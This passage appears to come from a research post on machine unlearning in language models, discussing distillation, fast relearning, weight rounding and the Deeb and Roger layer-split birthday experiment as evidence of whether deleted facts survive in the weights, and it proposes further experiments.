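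The student can learn anything the teacher's outputs still reveal. Distillation gave worse results when the first unlearning step had left the teacher with more of the unwanted ability. Similarly, a teacher that no longer outputs "Italy" in English but does in Hindi could pass the fact on through Hindi text. Lee and colleagues tested broad abilities, so how well distillation removes single facts is still unknown.

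### Does recovery reveal a surviving copy?

Another experiment by Lee and colleagues shows that a model's outputs reveal little about what knowledge is left in it. They trained a model on English alone, then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs on both English and Korean text almost matched the English-only model's. They also trained a randomly initialized network to imitate the same outputs. When all three were then trained on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two.

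The difference must come from the weights, since the outputs were nearly the same. But fast relearning doesn't show that the model still held particular facts in Korean. It may have kept only useful vectors for Korean words, or connections that were easy to adapt, and learned the rest from the new text.

Retraining on unrelated facts gives stronger evidence that the information survived deletion, because the training text can't supply the answers. Rounding the weights also gives stronger evidence, because it uses only the weights themselves, so any fact that the rounded model recovers must have been in the unrounded weights. In both cases, the information survived because the weights stayed close to their original state, so survival and closeness are the same explanation.

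An unlearned fact can be recovered even if the model stored only one copy. If unlearning only slightly changes the weights that hold a fact, rounding those weights can restore it. Deeb and Roger also built a case in which unlearning left the stored facts intact and only stopped the model from using them. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the lower half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the upper half, so the lower layers still held the birthdays. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%.

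A model may relearn a deleted fact quickly because some information about it survived, or because the model easily learns facts of that kind. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by teaching a model invented facts with randomly chosen answers, unlearning them, and retraining it on the original answers for some facts and equally plausible new answers for others. If the model learns the original answers faster, its weights still contain information about them. If both take equally long, the relearning speed reflects only the model's ability to learn such facts.

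Researchers could also test whether redundancy matters by training the same facts into one group of layers in one model and two groups in another, then applying the same unlearning method to both. Before unlearning, they would need to check that either group alone is enough for the second model to recall the facts. If unlearning damages direct recall equally in both models but the facts come back more easily in the second, the extra copy is probably the reason.
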